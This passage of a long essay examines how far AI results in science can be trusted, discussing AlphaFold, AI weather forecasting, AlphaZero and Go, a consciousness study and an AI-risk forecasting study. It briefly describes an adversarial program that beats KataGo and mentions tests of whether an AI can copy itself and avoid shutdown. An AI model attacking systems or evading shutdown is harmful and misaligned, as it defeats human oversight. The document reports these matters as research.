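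A low score often indicates that part of a protein is disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape. Many proteins contain such regions. AlphaFold still has to output a position for every atom, so it usually draws these regions as loose ribbons with low scores, and a user who ignores the scores could mistake a ribbon for a real shape. When DeepMind released predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, only 58 per cent of the amino acids scored above 70, the level it calls confident. Predicting how a flexible region moves is even harder. In the 2024 round of CASP, none of the 35 submissions for one short flexible link came close to matching both kinds of measurement of it.

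High confidence scores are less reliable than they look. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, a team led by Tom Terwilliger compared predictions directly with X-ray data and found that even some very confident ones had the wrong local details or overall arrangement. The team estimated that about 10 per cent of the most confident predictions contain errors too large for detailed uses such as drug design.

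A confidence score can also be correct without answering the user's question. *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM* describes researchers who had a blurred image of an unidentified protein in the shell of a virus. AlphaFold's predicted shapes for all four candidate sequences had high confidence scores, so the researchers had to fit the shapes to the image to identify the protein.

These limits matter more as the number of predictions grows. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that researchers have added almost two million "high-confidence" complexes to AlphaFold's public database. If 5 per cent of them were wrong, to pick a figure for illustration, the database would have gained nearly 100,000 false complexes. Experimenters will never check most of the new entries.

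### Do the models respect chemistry?

A single changed amino acid can make a protein unstable and cause disease. In 2023, Marina Pak and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold can detect this. They compared how much its confidence changed after a mutation with how much the mutation destabilised the protein in measurements, and found very weak correlation or none. This is less surprising given that one mutation barely changes AlphaFold's comparison with related proteins, and that its training data consist of proteins that did fold.

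A sharper test is to change a protein so drastically that any chemist would know what should happen. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) does this with AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, which predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. One of the test proteins binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the protein's pocket hold ATP's negatively charged parts in place. The researchers replaced these amino acids with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which cannot hold ATP. All four programs still put the ATP in the pocket. When the researchers instead filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid, the programs still tended to put the ATP there, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

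The programs had seen many proteins with ATP in this kind of pocket, and their predictions seem to have relied more on that resemblance than on the forces between atoms. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports a similar failure for single proteins, whose predicted shapes persist despite mutations that should disrupt them. The confidence scores failed too. These failures are consistent with the CASP results, because natural proteins rarely have such mutations. But people who design new proteins or drugs often work with sequences and molecules unlike any in nature. *AlphaInterp* points out that if AlphaFold mainly matches patterns from its training data, the tools built on it will have the same limits.

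### Weather forecasts without equations

Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right. They compare every forecast with readings from weather stations, balloons and satellites, and score temperature, wind and other quantities separately for each number of days ahead. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. AI models learn from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, and repeat this step to forecast further ahead.

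In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. On 25 February 2025 the Centre began running its own AI model, AIFS, as a regular service. It said that AIFS outperformed its physics-based model by up to 20 per cent on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The Centre still runs the physics-based model, and AIFS depends on it, because each AIFS forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that the Centre makes by combining observations with that model.

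A good average score can hide a weakness at predicting extremes. Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the town it misses will be calm. Forecasters often score errors by squaring them. A model that picks one town scores 0 if right and 30² + 30² = 1,800 if wrong, an average of 900. A model that forecasts 15 for both towns always scores 15² + 15² = 450. The second model's average error score is half as large, though it never forecasts a storm. Partly for this reason, the Centre added a version of AIFS in July 2025 that makes dozens of forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes.

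Record-breaking weather is even harder to predict, because the training data contain nothing as extreme for that location. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues tested GraphCast and two Chinese AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The European Centre's physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated temperatures on record hot days, and the error was larger when the temperature exceeded the old record by more. These AI models date from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones may do better.

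Also in 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested more directly how a model's training affects its forecasts of extremes. They retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data with all hurricanes of category 3 or above removed. The retrained model predicted that category 5 storms would be much weaker than they were. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

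AI weather models have passed some tests of their physics. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested Pangu-Weather on artificial situations, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics, and the simulated atmosphere responded much as expected from theory. This is better evidence that the model has learned something general than a high average score would be, though the model still made errors on record hot days.

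### What a run of successes proves

Suppose forecasters count a temperature forecast as a failure if it is wrong by more than five degrees, and a model has made 300 forecasts without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of such a run would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The forecasters can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, after *n* forecasts without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)*ⁿ* is close to 5 per cent.

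The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the next one comes from the same source. A model might fail on one ordinary day in a thousand but on half of all record-breaking days. If one day in a thousand breaks a record, the model's overall failure rate is only 0.15 per cent. It then has a 64 per cent chance of going 300 days without a failure, even though it has a 50 per cent chance of failing on the next record-breaking day.

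To show that the failure rate on record-breaking days is below 1 per cent, forecasters would need about 300 such days without a failure. At one weather station this would take around 800 years. Using many stations is faster, but a single heatwave can break records at hundreds of them, and those records together count as little more than one test.

### Computational reliabilism and new cases

Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable but opaque process can justify belief in its results, is a natural defence of both AlphaFold and AIFS. It extends the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of justified belief to computer simulations. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone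 understood the retina.

Two of their four kinds of evidence for reliability, tests against the world and a record of past success, are unusually strong here. Agreement between different models is weaker evidence than it was for traditional simulations, because most structure predictors learned from the same public collection of protein shapes, and most of the successful methods in the 2024 round of CASP used some version of AlphaFold. All four programs put ATP into the ruined pocket, so comparing them would have reassured a user that the wrong answer was right.

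The main objection is that tests show a process to be reliable only for cases like those tested. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that an AI more accurate than human researchers might not remain so in new domains. Philosophers have long raised a related objection to Goldman's theory, called the generality problem. Every prediction belongs to many classes. AlphaFold's prediction for a mutated human protein, for example, belongs with all its predictions, with those for human proteins and with those for mutated proteins. AlphaFold may be very reliable in the first two classes and poor in the third, and the theory includes no rule for choosing which one counts.

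A reliabilist can reply that every method has this problem, including physics experiments and clinical trials. The sensible response is to test the method on more kinds of cases, as CASP does when it adds new categories, and to claim reliability only for the kinds on which it passes.

This is a good reply for someone who uses AlphaFold on an ordinary protein. It helps less when a case is new, because the user then has to judge whether it resembles the tested ones in the ways that matter. A theory can help with that judgement. Energy is conserved even on a record hot day, so forecasters have a reason to expect a physics-based model to keep working, although parts of it are also tuned to past weather. To check an AI model, they have to wait for enough extreme days or build artificial tests like those with the missing hurricanes.

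### Does science need people to understand?

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz argues that scientists should stop expecting to understand how AI reaches its results. He gives the example of detecting top quarks, short-lived particles that physicists identify from the debris they leave. The traditional method looks for signs that physicists understand, such as evidence of a W boson in the debris. A neural network trained on simulated collisions does significantly better. Researchers can extract a few simple quantities from the network, but the full network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks the network's value lies in this extra accuracy, and he expects the part that people can't interpret to grow.

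Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. Schwartz replies that nobody should expect us "to teach calculus to a cat", and that people may be in the cat's position with respect to machines. Physicists value symmetry and good notation partly because they make physics easier for people, and a machine may not need either.

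Schwartz's example depends on human understanding more than he admits. The simulated collisions come from programs that physicists wrote using the Standard Model. If those programs describe the debris wrongly, the network will learn the mistake, and a person who understands the physics has the best chance of noticing it. Some physicists fall between the two extremes. David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow, for example, told Malone in *AI's black box problem* that he considers reproducibility more important than interpretability.

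Heidari and Mohseni defend the opposite view from Schwartz's. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why its answers are correct. People should use its answers, they say, but would still lack something science exists to provide, a shared human understanding of the world that each generation can pass on. They give three reasons for wanting this understanding: it is valuable in itself, it helps people notice and correct failures, and people who do not understand what is being done cannot effectively object to it.

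An oracle like AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds into it. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, use AlphaFold as their main example and quote the chemist Alan Fersht, who called working out how a protein folds "a different type of challenge" from predicting its shape. A biologist who wants to know why a protein sometimes misfolds needs to know the steps in between. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, similarly say that science aims at explanations people can interpret, and that a formula may fit the data without being scientifically meaningful.

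Heidari and Mohseni's second reason is the strongest, because it should persuade even someone who wants only accurate predictions. A biologist who knows that AlphaFold relies on amino acids evolving together can predict that it will struggle with antibodies. An antibody develops within weeks in one person's body, so it and its target have no long shared history for AlphaFold to use. The biologist needs to understand the method and the biology to see this, but she doesn't need to interpret the network's millions of numbers.

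The two sides disagree less about practice than about the aims of science. Heidari and Mohseni accept that doctors may use a treatment that works in trials before anyone can explain it, as doctors have long done with lithium. They ask scientists to label such findings as verified but not understood, and to explain first the ones whose failure would do the most harm. Schwartz could accept the labels and still doubt that people will manage to explain the findings. But he bases that doubt largely on a comparison between the growth of neural networks and the slow evolution of brains. The comparison does not show how much people could learn from a machine if someone tried to teach them.

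## AlphaZero's chess: how much superhuman knowledge can people learn?

Matthew Schwartz compares people facing a machine's knowledge to a cat facing calculus, which assumes that teaching would fail. Chess is a good test of this assumption because programs play far better than any person and it is easy to see whether a player has improved. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, give the free program Stockfish a rating of over 3,550 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, 2,851. By the usual rating formula, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. Jeannot (2026) notes in *The Industrialization of Research* that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain an engine's move.

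In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas that the chess program AlphaZero uses but people don't know, and then to teach them to four of the world's best players.

### Finding the concepts

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts in the network.

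To find unfamiliar concepts, Schut and colleagues took two versions of AlphaZero, the stronger of which should score about 61 per cent against the other. They collected positions in which the two chose different moves, since those positions should involve things the program learned late in training.

The network turns each position into a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers the team studied. The team defined a concept as a list of weights, one for each number, most of them zero. A position's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight. For each starting position, the team took the line of play AlphaZero chose and other lines it explored and rejected. A computer then looked for a small set of nonzero weights that scored the chosen line higher than the rejected ones at every step.

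Suppose the network represented each position with only three numbers, and a position in the chosen line was (2, 5, 1) while one in a rejected line was (2, 1, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) give these positions scores of 5 and 1, so the second number may represent something that AlphaZero's plan increases. The team also ran the comparison in reverse to find things that a plan avoids. The method misses any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way than a weighted sum.

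Most of the candidate concepts were useless, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter kept only concepts that another program could learn. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

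The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main patterns from each collection. They kept a concept only if a combination of AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced it more accurately than a combination of the same number of human patterns. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. "Novel" here means unusual in grandmasters' recorded games, so a grandmaster might understand a "novel" idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

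### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

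| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 first. Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. But the pawn move has weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, even though a queen is usually valued at 9 points and the other two pieces at 6 together. White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

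A club player can follow this explanation once someone has shown her the moves. It is much harder to say what the puzzle has in common with others on the same concept. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as using threats against an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position over the long term, and admit that this description may not capture it. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. He or she may have learned to find such moves without anyone, including the researchers, being able to state the idea behind them.

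The results are encouraging but weak. All four players improved, but if the teaching had no effect and each player was as likely to do better as worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. One player accounted for five of the eleven extra puzzles solved. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the average) of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be luck. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls that add up to eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three times the standard error, rather than about seven times.

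The study also had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and then tried the same final puzzles. Without one, nobody can tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players of this standard look for strange moves anyway, and they call the study a proof of concept. Their tests with the AI student, which did include such a comparison, give some reason to worry. The student trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than the student trained on random positions, so it seems to have learned something broader than the concept.

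### What Go players learned

The evidence from Go covers far more people. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capturing stones they completely enclose. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. A year later Ke Jie, the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a newer version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

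*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, another superhuman program, to grade 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before AlphaGo, a move that broke from known sequences scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's index of quality, compared with only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

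Players might have just memorised the programs' moves, so the team looked at situations where memory would not help. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves after the 20th also improved, although by then 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. This is good evidence that professionals learned something general enough to apply to new positions.

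Professional Go players seem to have learned little from watching AlphaGo win. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found that the improvement in their play came after October 2017, when free programs such as Leela Zero became available. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves. With the free programs, a player could try a different move and see how the program would answer and how its estimate of who would win changed. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from a program's reasoning and not from its moves alone. But the free programs also let professionals practise against a superhuman opponent whenever they liked, and the study cannot separate the effect of that practice from the effect of seeing the program's reasoning.

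Bilalić and colleagues describe a related study in which Korean professionals who had no access to the new programs during military service did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time for Go, but the result supports the view that the programs caused the improvement. Another study they describe found that the gain levelled off in less than two years, at about two percentage points in the chance of winning per move. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has had a Go rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With that difference, the best human player ever should win about one game in 1,600 against it.

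The same kind of program did not have this effect on chess. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions from the games of leading players between 1985 and 2021. The top players' accuracy mostly rose steadily, with a slight fall in 2020 and 2021. It did not jump when programs like AlphaZero arrived in the late 2010s. Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". He could be right, since a player's style can change without their moves becoming more accurate. Chess players had also been studying with superhuman engines for more than ten years by then, so they probably had less left to learn than Go players did in 2017.

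### Beating KataGo with bad Go

All these studies grade people by how well their moves agree with a program's judgement. This is reasonable on average, but superhuman programs can be badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

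The attacking program did not play good Go. It let KataGo build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring, although an ordinary club player would have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. When KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, versions of the trick still worked.

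KataGo's wins against normal opponents could not have revealed this weakness, because it involves a pattern that rarely comes up. For the same reason, it probably made little difference to the study of 5.8 million moves. But a student who copies a program's judgements may also copy its mistakes. The same risk applies to the grandmasters' puzzles, where an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

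### Are some truths closed to human minds?

Four grandmasters and a few hundred Go professionals learned things that had been beyond them. But some philosophers and scientists think there are truths that no person could learn. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand the theory. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the theory of electrons, even though electrons are real.

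McGinn thinks that human minds cannot grasp the explanation of consciousness. He assumes that some property of the brain produces consciousness. People know their own consciousness by introspection, but introspection does not show them the brain. When they look at a brain, they find only things located in space, such as cells and electric currents. He argues that explaining these things will only ever require more concepts of the same kind, so people will never arrive at the missing property. This last step is the weakest, because physicists have explained ordinary observations with concepts very unlike anything they had observed, such as the curvature of space-time. Researchers can also use people's reports of their experiences as evidence, and look for a concept that connects the reports with the brain.

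Noam Chomsky argues more generally, from biology, that people can hope to solve some questions, which he calls problems, but not others, which he calls mysteries. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argues that humans, as animals, have limits too, because the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language quickly must also make other things hard or impossible to learn. The astronomer Martin Rees points out that chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, and suspects that some aspects of reality are just as far beyond human brains, though perhaps not beyond machines.

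The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with animals. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. He starts from the theory of computation, which shows that a simple computer can carry out any calculation that a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds. A rat can't write down a definition of a prime number or learn one from another rat, but a person can use language, writing and computers to extend her memory and speed without any fixed limit. He concludes that the kind of mind people have doesn't put any explanation out of their reach.

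A person can, however, carry out a calculation without understanding it. With enough time, someone could apply the rules of Lean's kernel by hand to every line of Alpöge's proof and still not know why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Deutsch can answer that understanding is also a kind of computation, which a brain with enough notebooks could carry out. But if nearly all of that computation takes place in the notebooks, it is doubtful that the *person* understands anything. And an explanation that takes 380,000 years to read, like the proof about Pythagorean triples, is beyond every actual reader, even if a person could understand it in principle.

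Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis, in "The End of Science?" (2020), argue that people on McGinn's side confuse being unable to represent a theory in words, equations or any other form with being unable to find it intuitive. People can represent some theories that they don't find intuitive. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a student can calculate that one with sides 1 metre long has a longest diagonal of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 metres. Even physicists find quantum mechanics strange, yet they state it precisely and use it every day.

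This is a good reply to anyone who infers from our bafflement that a question is unanswerable. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis go further and say that anyone who claims an absolute limit must show that no combination of tools, such as notation, metaphors, instruments and collaboration, could overcome it. Nobody could show this, so the demand doesn't settle whether such a limit exists. Optimists have a similar difficulty, because the only successes they can cite are theories that people turned out to be able to grasp.

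Their distinction also leaves out code that represents a proof correctly but contains an argument people cannot at first follow, as happened with Alpöge's original code.

The chess study bears on the practical side of this dispute. Schwartz's cat would have made no progress, but if the study's results hold up, a world champion who misses an idea may still be able to learn it, even when a machine found the idea without human help and nobody can put it into words.

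The study has almost no bearing on whether there are truths that no human can understand. Schut and colleagues had discarded any concept that a weaker program failed to learn from examples, so they were unlikely to find one that people could not learn. Even if they had kept such a concept and the grandmasters had failed its puzzles, the reason could equally have been that the puzzles were too hard or the lesson too short. Superhuman knowledge is also unusually easy to teach in chess. The grandmasters and AlphaZero used the same board and rules, so the program's moves could serve as the lesson, whereas a new theory in physics might need concepts that the learner has no way to express.

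A grandmaster can also learn to find AlphaZero's moves without being able to confirm that they are the best ones. If she now plays the bishop to g5, she can work out many of the lines that follow and see why they favour White, but she cannot work out all of them and still relies on AlphaZero's record for the rest.

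## Consciousness and AI risk: when rival experts try to settle a dispute

A grandmaster has good reason to trust AlphaZero's moves because the program wins. Theories of consciousness have no comparable record, since nobody can independently check which brain activity produces experience. Forecasts about whether AI will destroy humanity may take decades to test. In both fields, rival experts have tried adversarial collaboration, in which they design a study together and agree beforehand what results would count against each side.

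### Two theories of consciousness

PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that a 2022 review listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and that a broader count in 2024 found more than 200. The Cogitate Consortium, an international group of researchers, tested two of the best known.

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed integrated information theory (IIT). He proposes that a system is conscious to the degree that it affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. A number called phi measures this. A camera's sensor may have a million light detectors, but none influences another. Cutting the sensor in half would therefore change nothing, so its phi is zero. Tononi expects phi to be highest towards the back of the brain. Nobody can calculate phi for a whole brain,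 because the calculation compares different ways of splitting the system. Even 100 cells can be split into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways.

The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is the leading advocate of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). On this view, many specialised processes in the brain, such as those that recognise faces, work without consciousness. A person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network, so that the processes behind memory, speech and decisions can use it. The broadcast starts with a surge of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to it. If a word flashes on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice, the visual areas may still respond, but there is no ignition.

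### What the two camps predicted

The Cogitate Consortium began with a meeting in Seattle in March 2018. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, some months before the group announced its first results. Tononi and Dehaene helped choose the predictions and the criteria for failure, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

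*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented symbols while watching for a few targets. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which shows more precisely when. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. All the pictures were easy to see, so neither camp could attribute a failed prediction to faint images.

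| Question | IIT camp | GNWT camp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mainly at the back, and the front adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas revealed the type of picture, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture, at the back | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, and the front responded only when the picture appeared |
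| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back with each other, throughout | Visual areas with the front, briefly | Neither pattern appeared on the agreed measure |

The electrodes gave the clearest results. A computer could tell faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time using activity at the back of the brain, and about 70 per cent of the time using activity in the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would give 50. But it could not tell from the prefrontal activity whether a face was turned left, right or forwards, although the participants could plainly see this. That is a problem for GNWT if the workspace is supposed to broadcast everything a person is conscious of.

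GNWT failed most seriously on timing. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but in the planned analysis none showed a burst at both the start and the end of its display. Ten electrodes in visual areas did show this pattern, so the method could detect it.

IIT did better on timing, but only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face was still on the screen. IIT's worst failure was in synchrony, which was briefer and at lower frequencies than Tononi's camp had predicted. This result is less secure, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for the test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. A different measure of synchrony, which the team treated as exploratory, gave GNWT some support.

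### How the camps responded

Each camp found something in the results to support its theory. Tononi's side said the results fit its main claim, that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. It blamed the missing synchrony on the small number of electrodes. Dehaene replied that the prefrontal cortex had ignited when pictures appeared, as he expected, and that participants may have paid no conscious attention to the pictures' disappearance. He also objected that the experiment never compared pictures people saw with pictures they missed.

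Tononi's excuse is better, because Ferrante and colleagues also mention the shortage of electrodes, though they say the study gave the prediction its best test so far. Dehaene may be right about attention, but he had accepted the prediction before anyone saw the data.

Suppose a theory's supporters say beforehand that a result is 90 per cent likely if the theory is true, and everyone agrees that it is 30 per cent likely if the theory is false. If the result fails to appear, someone who was 50 per cent confident in the theory should lower her confidence to 12.5 per cent. If the supporters then decide that the theory made the result only 50 per cent likely, she only needs to lower it to about 42 per cent. The two camps had agreed on which results would count as failures, but not on how unlikely each failure would be if the theory were true, so they could reinterpret the results afterwards.

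The study also tested only where and when the theories' supporters expect brain activity. It did not measure phi or test whether broadcasting makes information conscious. Supporters of either theory could therefore link it to a different part of the brain and keep its central idea. Other theories make some of the same predictions. For example, GNWT's failures also count against theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what people see.

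Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. But after the first results came out in June 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, partly because news reports had presented it as the winner. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, an outside scientist's commentary, concluded that IIT had not won but that its rival had done worse. That summer Christof Koch, a neuroscientist on the IIT side, conceded a 25-year-old bet to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had doubted that anyone would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain by then. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* links his concession to the collaboration's results.

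The two camps are still working together. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan similar tests on monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from individual cells far more widely than in people (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). In May 2026 the consortium also released part of its human data for others to analyse. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes the data.

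### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The AI experts thought AI was much more likely to cause human extinction this century than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the participants had not spent long enough considering each other's arguments.

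The institute therefore brought together a smaller group for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 participants were worried about AI and 11 were sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median worried participant spent 31.

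Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

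Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups also thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work. But they differed greatly on what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

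The sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) presents this as one of the study's most striking findings. Most of the disagreement was therefore about when a disaster might happen.

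### Questions that might change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring answer to some question. A reassuring answer would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and any other answer would raise it to 29.7 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two figures must average her current 25 per cent, because if she expected the answer to raise or lower her estimate on average, she should have changed it already.

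One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The worried participants would be somewhat reassured if years went by without one. But for a typical sceptic and worried participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

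Most of these questions run until 2030, so few have been answered, and people may dispute the answers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI system would count as copying itself if it merely started a new copy whenever one shut down, or whether it would have to break into secure computing centres and run there. The reader thought the second task would take a team of human engineers. A system could easily pass one version of the test and fail the other.

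In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster had put the chance of an AI system doing so by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the median expert at 8.6 per cent. The experts were less wrong, but when the institute checked its short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no clear link between people's accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. This fits the later study, in which progress in AI's abilities was mostly a weak crux. A sceptic who had expected slower progress could accept that she was wrong about mathematics and still doubt that a more capable AI would kill everyone.

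### If funders cannot judge people, can they judge an AI?

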